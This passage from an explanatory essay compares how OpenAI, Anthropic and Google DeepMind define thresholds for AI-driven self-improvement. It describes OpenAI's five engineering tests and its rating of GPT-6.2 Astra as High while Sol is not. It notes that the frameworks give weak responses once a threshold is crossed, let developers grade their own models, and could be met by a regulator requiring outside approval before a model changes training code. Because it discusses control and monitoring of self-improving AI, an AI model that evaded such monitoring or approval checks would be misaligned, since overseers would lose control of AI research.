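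| Google DeepMind, automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold, February 2026 |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI lets the company make two years of progress in one | Crossed, according to the company's stock market filing |

Google DeepMind has a separate level for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past. Anthropic used to have a threshold that a model would reach when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

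OpenAI's High level is close to a definition of machine-learning engineering skill, since it describes an excellent research engineer who assists somebody else. Its Critical level covers the rest of the argument, including research judgement and a large effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold acceleration caused by AI, while OpenAI's measure of speed requires a fivefold one. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is near Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

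A company can test a model against a job-based definition before using it widely. A speed-based definition covers everything that matters, including compute and judgement, but nobody can confirm the speed of progress until afterwards, and they still have to work out how much of it AI caused.

OpenAI's self-improvement ratings for its models changed during 2026. The system card for GPT-5.6 states that none of the three models in that family reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on the tests for that level. In the passages Zvi quotes, the company determines that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model for everyday work, does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same ratings a day later. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released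 outside the company.

OpenAI used five tests. In the first, a model had to use code and logs to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed. In the second, it had to write a faster kernel for one of OpenAI's own chips. In the other three, it had to shorten the training of a small language model, improve a finished model through further training, and compete in a revised version of MLE-bench. Like the public benchmarks, these tests have targets set in advance, so they suit a threshold for engineering better than one for research judgement. Zvi considers the tests too limited to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

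Sol and Astra have the same ratings for cyberattacks and biology, and Zvi notes they are very close on OpenAI's version of the general capabilities index. But they fall on opposite sides of the self-improvement threshold. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests a regulator who relied on a general score could miss a difference in machine-learning engineering, the skill that matters most here. A direct test of that skill would also catch the licensed coding model, which had passed every test of breadth.

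The frameworks lack a strong response once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra with more monitoring and tighter access to its less restricted versions. The company's 2025 framework calls for halting further development only at the Critical level, and only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Developers also grade their own models and can change the rules. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

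A government could take the tests from these frameworks and attach its own consequences to the results. For example, it could require outside approval before any model above an engineering threshold could change a frontier model's training code. Inspectors would then need to check only a few codebases at a few companies, and the same model could still do other engineering work, such as repairing billing systems.
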